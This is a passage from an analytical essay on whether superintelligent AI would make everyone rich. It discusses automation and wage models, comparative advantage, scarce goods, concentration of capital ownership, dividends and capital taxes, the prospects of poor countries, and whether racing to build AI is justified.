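Korinek and Suh show one way it could happen. They suppose that there is always some task only people can do, but that AI keeps taking over a fixed share of the remaining tasks each year. People move to what is left, with ever more machines to help them. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, their formulas give these long-run results:

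| Share of remaining tasks that AI takes over each year | Growth in wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall |

Automation raises wages up to a point, because it gives people better tools. Beyond that point, it displaces workers faster than savers can pay for the equipment to employ them elsewhere. If AI eventually does every task, wages collapse no matter how fast or slow the automation is. The model's starting values imply a final wage about 64 percent below the initial one, unless automated research raises it again.

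Wages can also collapse before AI can do everything. In a scenario where AI reaches that point within five years, wages fall after about three. In another, AI quickly takes over many jobs but leaves a long tail of harder ones, and wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year. The recovery would be good for workers in the long run, but few households can wait several years for a decent wage.

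### Would scarce computing power protect jobs?

Zuckerberg expects an abundance of jobs. In the essay Meta published, he points out that most people were once farmers, and that app developers and data center operators hardly existed a generation ago. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* makes a similar point, that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. Two centuries of experience deserve some weight, but earlier machines could do only some kinds of work, so people always had other work to move to.

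He also argues, without relying on history, that computing power will always be limited, so using it for one thing means giving up another. If people can use AI to invent extremely valuable things, it would be wasteful to spend computing power on ordinary jobs, so those would be left for people. Economists call this comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still has the secretary do the typing, because her time is worth more in the operating theater.

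The argument shows that people may have something useful to do, but not how much they would earn. Suppose AI does ten times as much per hour as a person, even at the job where the person compares best. If an hour of AI costs $500, an employer would pay a person up to $50 an hour. If it costs $2, the limit is 20 cents. So wages are protected only as long as computing power stays expensive. But Zuckerberg also promises to build a great deal of it and sell it at the lowest possible price.

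Korinek and Suh expect the price to fall. They write that chips may earn very high returns at first, but companies can keep making more until chips earn no more than other kinds of capital. In the early stage, each extra chip pushes wages down. Wages start rising again once people have moved to jobs that AI can't do, if any such jobs remain.

Barnett makes the same objection, saying that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before cars. A reply to the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives the example of about a billion people in Africa who can't afford a healthy diet, though comparative advantage applies to them too.

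Customers might also prefer people to machines. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas considers a world where machines can make every commodity but people still work. A version of the essay on MIT FutureTech's page describes a café chain that tried more automation and fewer workers, decided it was a mistake, and started hiring more baristas. Its chief executive found that customers liked handwritten notes on their cups. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, whose work people may never want to give to machines.

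Such jobs could support a lot of people if the economy grew enough. If output rose 100-fold and people spent 5 percent of it on human services, workers would together earn about seven times as much as they do now. But customers would need money of their own. If a few owners received nearly all the income, everyone else's earnings would depend on how many workers, such as baristas and musicians, those owners chose to hire.

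Zuckerberg accepts that the transition may be hard if automation moves faster than people can learn new skills. Fore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an 'abundance of jobs'*, reports that Meta has put $115 million into an academy that trains data center technicians for free and guarantees graduates a job. That will help the graduates, but a five-week course for one occupation does little to prepare a whole workforce for automation.

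### Cheap goods, and goods that stay scarce

Wages matter less if everything gets cheap. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. The other 98 percent went mostly to consumers, as rivals copied the products and prices fell. If AI follows the same pattern, the public would gain nearly $50 for every dollar that AI companies keep.

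This is the optimists' best evidence, and it is a good reason to doubt that the labs themselves will end up with all the money. But the people who invent AI may not be the people who own the chips and robots. In the first wage example, those owners could still collect 60 percent of output even if the inventors kept just 2 percent. The consumers in Nordhaus's study also mostly had wages to spend, and low prices help only people who have an income.

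Free access has a similar limit. A free AI doctor or tutor could be worth thousands of dollars a year to a family that can't afford a human one. But Zuckerberg would auction the extra computing power so that it goes to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". An auction measures value in money, so someone who would pay $1,000 to design a better yacht will outbid someone who has only $10 to spend on a cancer diagnosis.

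Some things will stay scarce whatever AI can do. The philosopher Tyssedal's *The Mirage of Abundance* denies that AI can end scarcity at all. Anton Korinek agrees in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that there will always be scarcity in the economist's sense, where a good has a price above zero and people must choose what to give up for it. Examples include land, energy and original paintings, which people value partly because there is only one of each. Eurasia Review adds that people with plenty will still want more than their neighbors have. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) argues that in the workplace, competent writing has become almost free but good judgment has not.

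Everyone could be rich despite this kind of scarcity, since nobody needs an original painting. Scarcity is more serious when it affects necessities. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $20,000 on rent and $30,000 on everything else. If AI makes everything else 90 percent cheaper, the household can live as before on $23,000. If rent then doubles, it needs $43,000 and has gained much less. If its wages also halve to $25,000, it is $18,000 short.

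Whether rent would rise like that depends on what people do with their savings. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), scarce assets become more expensive only if automation leaves people with resources to spare after they have bought more of the cheap goods. If that happens, who loses depends on who owns the scarce assets. The paper is a theoretical draft written with extensive help from AI, and its human authors had not yet checked the proofs. Even so, a household that owns its home is safer than one that rents.

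The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that in an astronomically rich economy, even a tiny share would be a fortune. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) replies that this may not be true if growth is mostly in virtual goods while food stays limited and its price rises. Bostrom is right if AI can also multiply food and housing, perhaps with cheap energy and better crops, but not if companies use the land needed for them for something more profitable.

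### Who would own the machines

If most income goes to owners, who they are matters a great deal. In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would remove an important brake on inequality. In the past, owners who kept adding machines ran short of people to operate them, so the profit on each machine fell and wages rose. Machines that need no operators could keep earning money for their owners no matter how many machines were added.

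Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

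However, people hold different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house is of little use to an automated economy. Ownership of shares in public companies has a Gini coefficient of over 0.9, and 42 percent of Americans owned no such shares in 2022. Private companies, which few ordinary people can invest in, now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

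The gap could also widen by itself. Wealthy people tend to save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. If one family's fortune grows by 12 percent a year and another's by 10, the first will grow about two and a half times as much as the second over 50 years. If work no longer pays, the poorer family can't close the gap by working.

There are reasons to doubt this. Trammell and Patel accept that labor's share could rise if people remained necessary for some work, as in the second wage example. AI might also give small investors the same advice and opportunities as large ones, and heirs may waste their fortunes, as they often have. But Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* notes that past efforts to spread ownership achieved little. Margaret Thatcher's "people's capitalism" mostly ended with the sale of public housing, and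 American plans that give workers shares in their employers have had only a small effect.

### Dividends, public funds and taxes

That leaves payments from governments or companies. UTS's *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance?* (2026) argues that accounts of abundance rarely include a serious proposal for distributing it. Musk at least names a mechanism, checks from the federal government, and their cost can be calculated.

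Eurasia Review reports that some of the more excited forecasts reach a million dollars a year for each person by 2040. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $340 trillion a year, more than eleven times the American economy. Output would have to grow by about 19 percent a year until 2040, and the government would have to take all of that output.

A modest dividend is much more realistic. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so a tax of 10 percent of output would pay each person nearly $9,000 a year. After 20 years, the same tax would pay about $13,000 if the economy grew by 2 percent a year, and about $240,000 if it grew by 18 percent. So if premise 4 is true in its strong form, a fairly low tax would make premise 5 true too, at least in a country where the machines are located.

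A public fund could pay a dividend without a new tax each year. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and sends every resident a yearly check, usually for $1,000 to $2,000. Norway's fund is worth around $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. It holds shares in thousands of companies worldwide, so Norway will profit from AI even if no Norwegian company builds it.

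Building a fund that size for a large country would be difficult. If the United States spent 3 percent of a fund each year, as Norway roughly does, it would need about $113 trillion to pay everyone $10,000 a year. That is probably more than all American public companies are worth. A government could instead take small stakes in AI companies early and let the stakes grow. But it would have to do so before knowing which companies would succeed, and it would then profit from the companies it was supposed to regulate.

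Trammell and Patel prefer a steep tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They think redistribution could become easier in one respect, because the economy would no longer depend on rewarding people for hard work. But investors can move their capital to countries with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 percent a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one. If robot factories earned 100 percent, that would take at most a year. The tax would therefore need international agreement at a time when the countries that refused could grow fastest.

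Land can't move, and a tax on it doesn't reduce the supply. But natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income, which limits what such a tax could raise. Large inheritances are a better target, because taxing them probably reduces saving by less than other taxes on capital would.

Trammell and Patel claim that labor's share of income will fall to zero, and that a global tax on capital would then be essentially the only remedy. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates these claims. The second could be false even if the first were true. In a note added later, Trammell and Patel say that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in the simplest model of an automated economy. It would give everyone an income, although ownership would keep becoming more concentrated.

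UTS recommends the work of Gabriel Zucman, an economist who wants to tax billionaires. He has estimated that a worldwide minimum tax of 2 percent on their wealth would raise between $200 billion and $250 billion a year. That would pay for many vaccines, but it comes to less than $31 a year for each person on Earth, so taxing today's billionaires can't make everyone wealthy. The same tax might raise far more after automation, if voters still had enough political power to keep it.

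### Countries without AI firms

Musk predicted better medical care for everyone in the world, but the US federal government sends checks mostly to Americans, and a country can't tax a data center outside its borders.

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had many workers and little equipment, so imported machines and methods raised their output a lot. Trammell and Patel argue that this catch-up would stop if machines no longer needed workers, because low wages would no longer attract investors. Each country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital it already had.

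Some countries have something else to offer, such as the Gulf states, where American companies are building data centers because of the oil. But most poor countries have little that would be valuable in an automated economy, and foreigners own much of it, including about half of South Africa's natural resources.

Rich countries could share their wealth voluntarily. In 2024 they gave about a third of 1 percent of their national income in aid, a little over $200 billion. If their economies grew tenfold and they gave the same share, the aid would come to about $320 a year for each of the 6.5 billion people in developing countries. That would help the poorest a great deal, but it would not amount to abundance.

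Low prices and free services may therefore help these countries more than transfers. A village with a phone and a good AI doctor would be better off even if its income stayed the same. But the villagers would still have to buy medicine, and they may have lost the export jobs that paid for it. Premise 5 is weakest here because it relies on governments being generous to other countries, which they rarely have been.

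### Does abundance need a race?

Even if superintelligence would make everyone rich, that alone wouldn't be a reason to hurry. People would benefit because the technology existed, and most would hardly care which company built it first. Suppose superintelligence made the economy grow 18 percent a year. If it arrived two months later, output at any given date after that would be about 3 percent lower, and the world would reach each level of wealth two months late.

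Competition clearly helps consumers by keeping prices down, but companies can compete on price without racing to finish first. Drug makers, for example, have to wait for approval, and generic medicines still become cheap once several companies sell them.

Longer delays do have a downside. About 60 million people die every year, and many more live with illness or poverty. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. There are 8.2 billion people alive, so a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than about 0.4 points.

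These thresholds are low compared with the risks that many AI researchers accept, and they would be lower still if the calculation counted future generations. But delay saves lives only if people use the time to make AI safer. Delay could also leave the world without a defense against another disaster, such as a new plague.

People could still use AI while waiting for superintelligence. Researchers could keep using existing systems to look for drugs. The gap between the amount of code written and the amount of software released suggests that companies would take years to make full use of the AI they already have. Governments could also relieve a good deal of poverty with today's wealth, if they chose to.

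A slower pace might even spread the gains better. Korinek and Suh calculate how a government could make wages grow as fast as possible if AI could do everything within 20 years. The government would leave automation alone for the first 14 years and then slow it down, so that wages kept growing instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first, but eventually the economy would give up almost everything it could have produced. On those figures, a permanent limit would be extremely expensive. A delay of a few years would cost far less and give countries time to set up a fund or agree on a tax before the owners of AI became too rich to need anyone's consent.
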